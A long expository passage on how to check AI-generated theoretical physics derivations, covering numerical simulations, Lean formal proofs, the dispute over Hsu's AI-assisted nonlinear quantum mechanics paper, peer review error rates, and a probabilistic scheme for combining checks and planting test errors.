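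Rounding can also make a correct formula fail a numerical check. Three of the six methods for the cosmic string integral rely on power series related to the one for the cosine. At N = 20, the argument of the cosine is 20π, or about 63, and the largest terms in its series are around 10²⁶. They have to cancel almost completely, because a cosine is never larger than 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only 16 digits, so it can leave an error of around 10¹⁰. One of the methods worked well for small N but failed completely at N = 20. Brenner and colleagues' software discarded candidates for numerical instability as well as for algebraic errors, so it may have rejected some correct formulas.

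AI agents that run simulations make mistakes of their own. *PRBench* (2026) tested agents on reproducing computational results from 30 physics papers. The best scored 34%, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. The agents often understood the method but failed to get the numbers right. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) reports much better results for an agent working on calculations that fitted its time budget. It matched 75.8% of 571 published values to within 5% and 83.2% to within 10%, with a median deviation of 0.9%. But only 6 of 111 papers received the top grade, for an exact reproduction.

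An agent like the second one could usually detect the missing factor of two in example B. It could not reliably detect a difference of 0.2%. About one in six of its values was off by more than 10%, so a mismatch would not prove that a derivation was wrong. Some of those mismatches may come from errors in the papers. Both studies date from early 2026, and newer agents may do better.

Before using a simulation to judge a derivation, a grader should test it on a similar problem with a known answer, then repeat the run on the actual problem with a finer grid, a larger box or more digits. The test problem has to involve the doubtful step. For example, a simulation that gives the right lifetime for a decay into two different particles could still count identical particles wrongly.

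### What experiments can settle

A measurement tests the theory and the derivation together. Suppose an experiment finds a real particle like Φ, with the masses and μ from example B, and measures its lifetime as 157. The flawed derivation would match the data, and the correct one would not. This could happen if the real particle also decays in a second way, at the same rate, that the theory leaves out. The correct derivation would still follow from its assumptions, but those assumptions would be wrong. If the question asks what a stated theory predicts, an experiment alone can't decide the grade.

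Fitted constants also make experiments harder to interpret. Physicists use the shapes of particle collisions to measure the strength of the strong force, so a mistake in the theoretical formula can shift the measured strength without an obvious mismatch between the formula and the data. Comparing several fits can reveal such a mistake. Schwartz's paper cites a study of heavy jet mass, a quantity related to the C-parameter. The fitted strength depended heavily on which part of the data the physicists used when they left out resummation, but including it gave a value compatible with those from other quantities.

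Few collisions have a C-parameter near 3/4, and the new prediction has an uncertainty of 15% to 20% there, so comparing it with data could reveal a large mistake in the formula but not a small one.

Other results have no direct data. The gluon formula applies to complex momenta or to a space with two dimensions of time, so no collider can test it. The jamming theory is exact only in infinitely many dimensions. Its exponents are nearly the same in ordinary packings, so experiments can provide indirect support, but a small disagreement could come from the difference in dimensions rather than an error in the derivation. Nobody has confirmed that cosmic strings exist, and even if detectors found gravitational waves that fitted the formula, physicists would still have to rule out other sources.

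## Proving the derivation in a theorem prover

A theorem prover can check an argument for every allowed value, not just the values tried in a numerical comparison, because it accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated definitions and axioms. Most recent work on formal proofs in physics uses a prover called Lean. A grader who receives a Lean proof doesn't have to check the steps, but does have to read the theorem's statement carefully, because Lean doesn't check whether the statement matches what the physicist meant.

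### What someone has to write first

In a small example from *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and define its kinetic energy as ½mv². They then state and prove the theorem that the kinetic energy is never negative. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, and regardless of how many attempts it took.

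Lean is stricter than computer algebra. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) explains that a prover permits an operation only with a proof that it is valid. An assumption that a SymPy user can declare and forget, such as that every symbol is positive, becomes part of the theorem in Lean, where a reader can see it.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, gives a value even to expressions that physicists would call undefined. For example, 1/0 is 0, and so is the square root of a negative real number. If M = 10 and m = 6 in example B, Φ is too light to decay. The formula for Γ then gives 0, which happens to be right, but the lifetime 1/Γ is also 0 when it should be infinite. The theorem therefore needs the assumption M > 2m, and Lean may report no error if the author leaves it out.

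### Example B in outline

To put the 12-step derivation into Lean, an author could divide it like this:

| Part of the derivation | What the author does in Lean |
|---|---|
| Masses and interaction strength | declares real numbers and assumes m > 0 and M > 2m |
| From the interaction to the amplitude 2μ (steps 1 and 2) | assumes the rule, or builds it from a definition of quantum fields |
| From the amplitude to the decay rate (step 4) | assumes the rule, or derives it from a theory of how quantum states change with time |
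| Momentum of the products (steps 5 to 7) | proves it from conservation of energy and momentum |
| Counting the outcomes (step 9) | defines an outcome, then proves the count |
| Integral over directions (steps 8 and 10) | proves it |
| Remaining algebra (steps 3, 11 and 12) | proves it |

The proofs are ordinary mathematics, and the integral is little more than the surface area of a sphere. The two rules are physics, and deriving them would take far more work than the rest of the table. Some of the groundwork exists, including a Lean version of Wick's theorem, which covers how fields pair up. The 2 in the amplitude comes from this pairing.

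Whether Lean catches the mistake in step 9 depends on how the author states the rule for the rate. If the author assumes that Γ is 1/(2M) times the squared amplitude, summed over all directions of one particle, then the flawed formula follows and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Now suppose the author puts the particles in a box, as in the second derivation, and defines an outcome as an unordered pair of momenta, {p, −p}. Step 9 then amounts to the claim that there are as many outcomes as allowed momenta. But six momenta form only three such pairs, so the claim is false, and the author would have to find the missing factor of 1/2 to finish the proof.

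In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) proposes turning each unproved piece of physics into a named assumption and writing a "dictionary" that links every physical quantity to a mathematical object. For example B, the assumptions would include the rules for the amplitude and the rate, and the dictionary would define an outcome. The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but not the conditions written into the theorem itself. Douglas puts the physical assumptions in those conditions, so a grader has to read them as well as the list.

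### Theorems that say too little

*AxQM* (Yin, Taylor et al., 2026) shows how a correct Lean proof can have almost no content. In its example, the task is to show that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance that grows as the square of the time. An author could define the distance as ½at² and then prove that it equals ½at². Lean accepts this proof, although it skips the derivation. A faithful version would describe the position as a function whose second derivative is a, with zero position and velocity at the start, and derive ½at² from that.

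Yin and colleagues found subtler cases in published test problems on quantum algorithms. One problem asks for a proof that an error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of steps, so a single constant K must keep the error at most K/m for every m. The Lean version allows a different K for each m, so choosing K = m × error proves the statement for any error, even one that grows. In another problem, about the output of a quantum circuit, the Lean version assumes what the circuit does to certain states without ever describing the circuit, which leaves almost nothing to prove.

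Automatic translation can leave out the physics too. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to translate 200 university-level physics problems and solutions into Lean. One physicist supervised the work, which took a month and cost about $50. Lean accepted all 200, but more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs replaced physical objects with simpler ones, such as a single complex number in place of a quantum state. In one electrostatics problem, the original solution evaluates an integral along a path from infinity, but the Lean proof shows only that x − 0 = x.

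Meadows and colleagues also tested models without supervision and had a language model judge whether each translated problem statement kept the logic of the original. Lean accepted 51.5% of the translations by Kimina-7B, a small specialised model, and 14.5% of GPT-5.1's first attempts. But the judge found that 10.5% of Kimina's translations kept the logic, compared with 76.5% of GPT-5.1's. Newer models probably do better on both measures, but a high acceptance rate wouldn't show that the translations are faithful.

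### Example A and an integral that equals zero

Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with the propagator in *Formalization of QFT*. They constructed a free quantum field in Lean and proved that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. The construction uses the function mK₁(mr)/(4π²r), the answer to example A. They first defined this function as an integral over momenta, as physicists usually do. A mathematician who joined the project noticed that the integral does not converge absolutely and that in some contexts it could count as zero.

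Mathlib's standard integral is one of those contexts, because it returns 0 for any function that is not absolutely integrable. The integrand that defines D in example A is not absolutely integrable, so someone who copied the integral into Lean unchanged could prove that D = 0 and that the correct formula is wrong.

Douglas and colleagues switched their definition to the Bessel function formula. This suited their purpose, but it would not suit a grader of example A, because the theorem would then be true by definition. A better statement would include the factor exp(−εp) from the earlier numerical check and define D as the limit as ε goes to zero. The author would have to prove that this limit is the Bessel function formula.

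The project began in July 2025 and took about nine months. The first release assumed three mathematical results without proof, and later versions proved or avoided them. Several times, the team found that its definitions, including its first version of the axioms, were wrong. Its most reliable check was to prove something extra that should follow from each new definition, and one such test usually exposed a mistake. In example B, a grader could ask for a proof that renaming the fields leaves the lifetime of Φ unchanged. The rule that sums over all directions would fail this test.

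### An error in a published paper

Volunteers maintain Physlib, the main physics library in Lean. It began as a high-energy physics project, which *HepLean* (2024) introduced, and later became PhysLean before merging with a quantum information library. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add some standard results to Physlib and found an error in a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel.

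The paper concerns a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one, and asks when the potential energy has a lower limit. Along any one direction in the space of field values, the potential is

V = J₂K + J₄K²,

where K ≥ 0 measures the size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction. The paper's condition is that, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This guarantees a lower limit along each direction, but it doesn't guarantee one limit that holds for all of them.

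Tooby-Smith's counterexample includes a family of directions with J₂ = −sin t and J₄ = (1 − cos t)², where t is an angle. The lowest value of the potential V along each direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which is about −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01. It falls without limit as t approaches zero, so V has no lower bound even though it satisfies the paper's condition.

The quantum algorithms problem contains the same confusion between a separate bound for each case and a single bound for all cases. Lean exposed the confusion in the Higgs paper because Tooby-Smith had stated the theorem correctly and the proof did not go through. In the quantum algorithms problem, the theorem statement itself contained the confusion, so the proof went through easily.

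The error affects only borderline potentials, and Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work. He wrote the Lean code with little help from AI. He chose the paper because it seemed likely to be correct, and it was one of the first research-level physics papers anyone had tried to formalise. That suggests such errors may be common, though a few papers are not enough to estimate how common. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a theorem in quantum information whose original proof had a gap. Another team found further small imprecisions when formalising the corrected proof in Lean.

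Lean's coverage of physics is growing but uneven. Yin and colleagues formalised 505 of 687 items from a standard textbook on quantum computing. The rest included essay questions, intuitive arguments and systems with infinitely many independent states, so this library would not be enough for the quantum fields in examples A and B. Other projects have added tensor index notation and, in *Lean4Physics* (2025), a system of units.

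### Proofs with millions of lines

The length of a proof is no longer the main obstacle. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic describes an earlier project in which Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The only Lean that people wrote for it was the one-line statement of the theorem.

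The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified Alpöge's proof within a day, without anyone having to understand it first. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a readable account, but the 265-page draft of November 22 still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

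Independent checkers are useful because provers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a short, bogus proof appear as checked in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers have since fixed it. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

A grader can follow a similar procedure on a smaller scale by compiling the files, searching for "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), listing the axioms, and running a second checker. An expert then needs to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

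That last step is much harder in physics, where most open problems have no vetted statement in a library. Krippendorf and colleagues judge that AI is still weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. A model that can write millions of lines of proof could probably handle all the mathematics in example B, but it could also base a very long proof on the wrong rule for counting outcomes.

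Proving a theorem about a physics equation does not show that the equation describes the real system. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations would stop describing them before that happened.

### Physics without a rigorous definition

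Some derivations can't go into Lean as written because nobody has defined the objects in them. A path integral, for example, adds up contributions from every possible configuration of a field. The usual formula multiplies infinitely many integration measures, but no such product exists. For a free field, mathematicians can construct the intended object another way, and Douglas and colleagues did this in Lean. Doing the same for the theory behind the strong force is part of an unsolved Millennium Prize problem.

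Example B has a simpler defect, in that its theory has no state of lowest energy. If μ = 1, M = 10, m = 3 and the field Φ is held at −10, the potential energy density is 5,000 − 5.5φ², which decreases without limit as φ grows. The theory therefore makes sense only as an approximation for small μ. A Lean theorem could establish the first term of the series for Γ, but there is no exact rate to compare that term with.

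Authors can still formalise the rigorous parts. Yin and colleagues give the example of the standard theory of superconductivity, which assumes an effective attraction between electrons and considers only a simplified class of quantum states. The energy gap and transition temperature follow rigorously from these two assumptions, so Lean could check that derivation. Only experiments can show whether the assumptions hold in a particular metal.

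Douglas applied this approach to the Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes how a certain quantum field theory behaves at low energy. Physicists trust it, but nobody can currently prove it from first principles. Douglas listed eight physical assumptions, proved their consequences in Lean with the help of some established mathematical results, and used outside reviewers and separate numerical calculations to check what he had assumed.

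### Does Lean expose hidden assumptions?

Douglas argues that the typical error in an AI-generated derivation is an invented or unstated assumption, and that formalisation exposes these. Some evidence supports this. About a quarter of the translations by Meadows and colleagues stated conditions that the original solution left out, such as a denominator not being zero, but only 2% did so without otherwise changing the argument.

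People can overlook an assumption even when it is stated explicitly. The quantum circuit problem was published even though its theorem assumed the circuit's behaviour. In the free field project, the propagator's integral failed to converge, but Lean did not flag this because it accepts the definition of an integral without a proof of convergence. A mathematician had to find the problem. Still, a page of definitions and assumptions is much easier to review than a long derivation.

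### When it is worth the cost

Douglas and colleagues report that formalising one textbook page has historically taken about a week. In February 2026, Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, a substantial result about Fourier transforms, in two days with almost no help. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining effort is the time experts spend on definitions and statements.

Formalisation is most useful for a claim that covers more cases than anyone can test and that an author can state with existing definitions. The Higgs result, for example, covers every potential in a family with 14 real parameters, and random numerical tests would almost never land on the borderline cases where it fails. *Physics as Code* (Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith, 2026) similarly replaced a computer scan of possible particle models with a proved classification, which can't miss a model within the stated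 bounds.

For routine algebra, Lean is rarely worth the effort. Douglas and colleagues found long calculations hard to formalise and see little benefit in repeating what a good computer algebra system already does reliably. In example B, an author could formalise just step 9, which SymPy can't check. They would define an outcome for two identical particles and prove how many momenta correspond to each outcome. The proof would be short and would supply the missing factor of 1/2.

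## Review by physicists

A Lean proof about step 9 of example B still depends on how someone defines an outcome, and the computer algebra check left six of the 12 steps for a person to read. That person also has to judge whether the theory and approximation suit the problem, whether each assumption applies, whether the result answers the question, and whether someone has already published or refuted it.

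If μ were 100 instead of 1 in example B, with M = 10 and m = 3, the correct formula would give a decay rate of 31.8 and a lifetime of 0.03. But the quantum wave of a particle with mass 10 takes 0.63 to complete one cycle, so this "particle" would decay long before then. The interaction is too strong for a lowest-order calculation, although the algebra, dimensions and limits are still right.

The derivation also assumes that Φ decays in empty space. In a gas of φ particles at a temperature of 5 in natural units, Φ would decay about 2.5 times as often, because φ particles are more likely to enter states that other φ particles already occupy. A physicist who knew the question came from cosmology would ask about this assumption.

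### The dispute over Hsu's paper

A recent dispute shows how difficult these judgements can be. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B, asks whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. Hsu explains in a blog post, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that the main idea came from GPT-5. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max in a loop where one copy of a model generated a step and another verified it.

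The Hamiltonian is the operator that determines how a quantum system changes. In ordinary quantum mechanics it doesn't depend on the system's current state, but in a nonlinear theory it does. Relativity has no universal "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and predictions must not depend on the choice. If x and y are too far apart for light to connect them, moving the slice forward at x and then at y must give the same state as doing it in the opposite order. Hsu derives this condition:

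[H(x), N(y)] + [N(x), H(y)] + [N(x), N(y)] + iħ(δ_yN(x) − δ_xN(y)) = 0

H is the ordinary energy density and N is the nonlinear addition. The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero if A and B commute (their order doesn't matter). δ_yN(x) is the change in N at x when the slice moves forward at y.

Hsu applied the condition to three theories. The first has N(x) = λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), where O(x) is a quantity at the point x and ⟨O(x)⟩ is its average in the current state. This theory is local, because N(x) involves only the point x. It satisfies the condition if quantities at distant points commute, but Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would eventually stop them from commuting. The other two are nonlocal and fail outright. One is a model by Kaplan and Rajendran in which N(x) depends on averages over the past of x.

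Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the condition tests for the wrong property:

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | passes | passes |
| Nonlocal | fails | fails |

The local nonlinear theory passes even though Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed around 1990 that such theories conflict with relativity. Their argument uses entanglement and measurement, which the condition leaves out.

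In Oppenheim's example, Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled spins. Bob's Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is the vertical component of his spin. At first ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so nothing happens. If Alice measures her spin and finds it pointing up, Bob's spin points down, ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1, and his Hamiltonian changes instantly.

This change alone would not carry a message, because a spin that points straight down stays there. But if Alice measures along an axis tilted by 45° from the vertical, Bob's spin starts to rotate whichever result she gets, and after a time of 1.11/λ its average component perpendicular to both axes is 0.71. If she measures vertically, this average stays at zero. With enough pairs, Bob could tell which axis she chose before a light signal from her could reach him.

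Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, challenges Hsu's argument about the local theory directly. Once the initial state is fixed, ⟨O(x)⟩ is just a function of time, and an ordinary unitary operator U describes the evolution. Any quantity A becomes U†AU. Since UU† = 1,

(U†AU)(U†BU) = U†ABU.

If AB = BA at the start, the evolved quantities also commute, which refutes Hsu's argument that they would stop commuting. Diósi later gave a general proof and worked examples in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026).

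Both critics find that Hsu's condition fails to rule out the local theory, but they disagree about whether the theory violates relativity. Oppenheim concludes that it does, while Diósi argues that its equation respects relativity and that faster-than-light signals appear only when someone makes a measurement.

Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails his condition, perhaps because "the new conditions are more powerful than you think". That is a reasonable defence of part of the paper, but it doesn't answer the objection about the local theory.

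Kajuri is more favourable in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He calls the central idea neat and considers the result on the Kaplan–Rajendran model potentially the most important. But he points out that GPT-5 missed a 1990s result by Torre and Varadarajan, which suggests that the equation Hsu started from may not be well defined even for a free field. Hsu replied that the result concerns evolution between distant slices, while his condition concerns tiny steps. Kajuri asked Varadarajan about this, who said that the tiny steps were the problem. Hsu suggested that a version with finitely many degrees of freedom might survive, and they left the question open.

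Oppenheim himself overlooked the main flaw at first. In the original version of his post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he accepted the mathematics and complained only that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. He added the objection about locality after a closer look.

### How many errors reviewers find

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers. Mathematics papers often have only one referee, who typically checks a few key places and anything that looks suspicious instead of reading every line. Referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they find a gap they can't follow, which the author then tries to fill. Greiffenhagen also cites a survey of 13 editors, only half of whom expected referees to check every detail.

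Referees also consider an author's track record. This is risky with a language model, which can do difficult work well and then copy a formula from the wrong system, as Claude did in Schwartz's calculation.

Medical journals have measured error detection directly. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* mentions a self-teaching package that slightly improved error detection, but the benefit disappeared within six months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a trial in which each review took just under two hours on average.

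Errors in a derivation differ from errors in a clinical trial, so a physicist might be better or worse at finding them than a reviewer of a clinical trial. But two hours is probably not enough for difficult theoretical work. Schwartz needed hours to confirm one wrong formula, and the two referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked on it for a whole summer.

### What students checked

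People who can't do a calculation themselves have trouble judging someone else's. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, studied 20 trainee physics teachers. Before seeing a problem, the trainees listed what they would check in a classmate's solution: the diagram, the mathematics, the assumptions, agreement with the question, and whether the result made physical sense.

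They then spent about 75 minutes in small groups on a problem about the electric field of a charged rod. Eight solved it at least partly. Afterwards, each student asked an AI model to solve it and read the response once:

| Student's own attempt | Accepted the AI solution | Leaned towards accepting it, after checks | Did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least partly | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| No consistent result | 0 | 10 | 2 |

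The two groups seemed equally cautious, but for different reasons. Students who had made progress checked signs, units and assumptions, much as they had said they would. The others mostly couldn't follow the integrals. One of them withheld acceptance because "I do not know whether they are correct".

All 20 AI solutions were correct, so the study can't show whether either group would have caught a mistake. It also had no comparison group that skipped the attempt, so something else may explain the caution.

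A student stuck on the integrals could still have tested the answer. The problem asked for the field at a point level with one end of the rod. If the rod is very long, the field's perpendicular component should be half that of an infinite rod, because two such rods placed end to end make an infinite one.

### Asking someone who has solved the problem

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent research questions from two unpublished papers on AI, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agent couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers knew the likely difficulties because they had already spent months on the questions.

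The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use per question. Its papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. In one, the agent tested a few ways to detect a problem in a model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the conclusion would not have followed even if every experiment had been sound.

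The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each review also took days, so the study covered only two papers. Ordinary conference review takes less time but is less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

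Physicists could use the same design with their own unpublished results, and mix in derivations by people to hide which ones came from a model. The reviewer's result might be wrong, as TheoPhysEval's contributors discovered, so a disagreement would still need checking. An open problem has no known solution, but a shadow evaluation on a similar problem can show which kinds of mistakes to expect from the model.

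### A review procedure

1. Match reviewers to the parts of the derivation. Hsu's paper needed someone who knew quantum field theory on arbitrary slices and someone who knew the older work on nonlinear quantum mechanics. Each reviewer should list the steps they don't feel able to judge.

2. Have each reviewer attempt the key step before reading the derivation. In example B, this means counting the final states of two identical particles, which takes a few minutes. A reviewer who has already written down the factor of 1/2 is much more likely to notice that step 9 leaves it out. Specialists in the Yale audit worked in a similar order.

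3. Ask for the first error and the reason it is wrong. An overall impression is hard to check and varies between people, as the Durham essay marks showed. If a reviewer finds no error, ask which steps they reworked and which they only read.

4. Use two reviewers who work separately. If each finds 30% of the errors, roughly the rate in the medical study, two would find 51% between them and it would take seven to find 90%. Even this assumes that they miss different errors. Some errors are hard for everyone, so the real figures would be lower.

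5. Settle disagreements with a check that both reviewers accept, and agree beforehand what each outcome would mean. In the Hsu dispute, the line of algebra with U settles whether distant quantities keep commuting. The calculation with the tilted axis settles whether Bob can receive a signal, provided that both reviewers accept the usual rule for measurements. In example B, the reviewers could use the change of variables that turns a decay into two different particles into decays into identical ones.

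### Reviewing with a model's help

Many physicists now use models to check their work. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty TheoPhysEval solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he sends GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers every day to look for errors. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he said. Because the model objects to nearly every paper, it is useful only if someone reads each objection. Kagan-Kans doesn't report how many of the objections were right, and OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.

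That can still be worthwhile. In TheoPhysEval, Astra's correct answers cost less than $3 each on average, for problems that take leading experts about a day, so most of what is required is the reviewing physicist's time. A model can also search for earlier results, which might have helped Hsu.

Models are less good at deciding which objections matter. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main criticisms but listed them among minor ones, and the agent treated all the criticisms as similarly important. The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it could recognise a good one.

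The bigger risk is that the author and the reviewer rely on the same model. Karch mostly avoids this problem if he wrote his old papers without AI. But if Astra derives a result and a referee asks Astra to check it, Astra can repeat the same misunderstanding and miss the error. A commenter on Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports receiving an AI-generated referee report from a large publisher's journal. This is only an anecdote, but it means an author can't assume that a person has read the paper.

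Using different models doesn't remove the risk. Hsu used three, and *How useful is AI for research?* (Hsu, 2026) recommends several verifiers because "different systems fail in different ways". But when Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the finished paper, none found the flaw until he pointed them towards it. Newer models may do better.

Reviewers should ask which models the author used and for what. In his paper's acknowledgements, Hsu says he used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", but in his blog post he credits GPT-5 with the main idea and describes using AI extensively for the calculations. A referee who read only the paper would not have known that the central condition came from a model.

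Like model judges, reviewers should record their own verdict before seeing another. They can then ask a model that the author didn't use for objections and earlier results, and rework any disputed step.

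## Combining the checks into a verdict

SCALAR's pass rule needs a reference answer. On an open problem, Niarchos and colleagues would count the outside constraints that a derivation satisfies, but a wrong derivation can satisfy many of them. For instance, the decay rate in example B is twice the correct value and still passes most of the quick checks.

### A rule that needs no answer key

Under a workable rule, the grader rejects a derivation, leaves it undecided, or accepts it with a stated probability of being right. The grader first confirms that the question has only one correct answer, then starts with the quickest checks. Checking dimensions, limits, signs and symmetries takes minutes, while computer algebra and blind model judges take somewhat longer. Simulations, second derivations, formal proofs and expert reviews can take days, so the grader should save them for derivations that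 have passed every other check and for steps that no other check has tested.

A hard constraint is one that every correct answer must satisfy. The grader rejects a derivation after a single confirmed failure of a hard constraint, however well it does on other checks. A failure is confirmed once someone has repeated the check and established that the constraint applies. Confirmation is needed because correct results sometimes fail a badly chosen check. For example, the correct propagator fails if the grader cuts off the momentum integral.

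An objection from a judge or a mismatch with a simulation is weaker evidence. The grader should rework the disputed step, and reject the derivation if the step is wrong and the result depends on it. The final formula may still be right, so the author needs to know which step failed.

Process scores should not raise the estimated probability that a derivation is correct, since a wrong derivation can get full scores for rigour and flow. A low score is still useful for choosing which step to test next.

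The verdict should come with a list of claims, what checked each one, and what nobody checked. For the 12-step derivation in example B, the list might look like this after the first checks:

| Claim | What checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The amplitude is 2μ (step 2) | computer algebra, using the interaction in the question | agrees |
| The algebra in steps 3, 7, 10, 11 and 12 | computer algebra | agrees |
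| The physics in steps 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 | one physicist, by reading | no objection |
| A lowest-order calculation is enough | comparison of Γ with M (Γ is 0.06% of M) | agrees |
| Each outcome counts once (step 9) | nothing | not checked |

Anyone who wants to use the lifetime can see from the last row what to test first.

### How much a passed check adds

The value of a pass depends on how often wrong derivations also pass. Suppose that 60% of a model's derivations are right, and that a check passes 98% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, as are the others in this example. For 1,000 derivations:

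| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After passing one check | 588 | 120 | 83% |
| After passing a second, independent check | 576 | 36 | 94% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of right derivations for each wrong one:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right)/P(pass if wrong).

Here the last factor is 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3. The odds start at 1.5, rise to 4.9 after one pass and reach 16 after two. Lowering the 30% to 10% would triple the factor, while raising the 98% to 100% would hardly change it.

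The second step is valid only if the checks are independent among the wrong derivations, so that the 120 that passed the first check are no more likely than the other wrong ones to pass the second. If the second check always agrees with the first, all 708 derivations pass it and the probability stays at 83%. Checking the sign of a rate by hand and then again in SymPy is close to this case. Most real pairs of checks fall between independence and complete agreement.

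A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. In the example, 280 wrong derivations and 12 right ones fail the first check, so a derivation that fails has a 4% chance of being right. Rechecking the failures should identify most of those 12.

### Three passes for the doubled decay rate

A grader who used these rates for the flawed derivation in example B would count three passes, for dimensions, positivity and the threshold. If the checks were independent, the probability would reach 98%. But a derived rate that is wrong only by a factor of two is certain to pass all three, just as the correct one is. The factor in the formula is then 1, so the passes don't help distinguish the two.

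The average pass rate of 30% doesn't show this. Suppose 100 of the 400 wrong derivations have only a wrong constant and always pass. The other 300 must then pass each check about 7% of the time to keep the average at 30%. After three checks, 565 right derivations and 100 wrong ones remain, so the probability that a remaining derivation is right is 85%, barely more than after the first check. The grader who assumed the checks were independent would have expected 11 wrong derivations to remain.

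Unlike the general checks, the change-of-variables check tests the constant. If 98% of the right derivations and 10% of those with a wrong constant pass it, 553 right and 10 wrong derivations remain, and the probability that a remaining derivation is right rises to 98%. This one check achieves more than the second and third general checks combined. Before choosing another check, a grader should ask which wrong answers could have passed all the checks so far.

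### Planting errors to measure the rates

To replace the invented figures with real ones, someone has to run the whole grading scheme on problems with trusted answers that are hidden from the graders. The test set should contain correct derivations and copies of them with one planted error each.

The errors should be of several kinds. For example B, they could include:

| Kind of error | Version to plant in example B |
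|---|---|
| Algebra | making p twice too large in step 7 |
| Convention | reading the interaction as (μ/2)Φφφ |
| Counting | leaving out the 1/2 for identical particles |
| Range of validity | using the lowest-order formula at μ = 100 |
| Missing requirement | stopping at Γ when the question asks for the lifetime |
| Circular reasoning | adjusting the amplitude to reproduce a published rate |

Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, warns against planting crude errors such as a flipped sign, because a grader can find them by checking the algebra without understanding the physics. He recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as using a formula outside its range of validity. Whoever plants the error should therefore carry it through to the final answer. Abram also notes that "find the error" is an easier task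 than "review this", because it guarantees that an error exists. Graders should be told to "review this".

A grader may also object to something nobody planted. Abram points out that this could be a false alarm or a real error in the original, and that automatic scoring can't reliably distinguish the two. A person has to look at every unexpected objection before counting it as a false rejection. The labels Ansari and colleagues used in the Yale audit can help sort these cases.

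False rejections need their own tests. *PACE* (2026), which concerns an AI agent for proving mathematical conjectures, includes six pairs of arguments that differ only in notation, sign conventions or other equivalent forms. Both arguments in each pair received the same grade. For example B, someone could write the same correct derivation in both published conventions for the interaction. A scheme that passes only one version is rejecting a correct derivation because of its notation.

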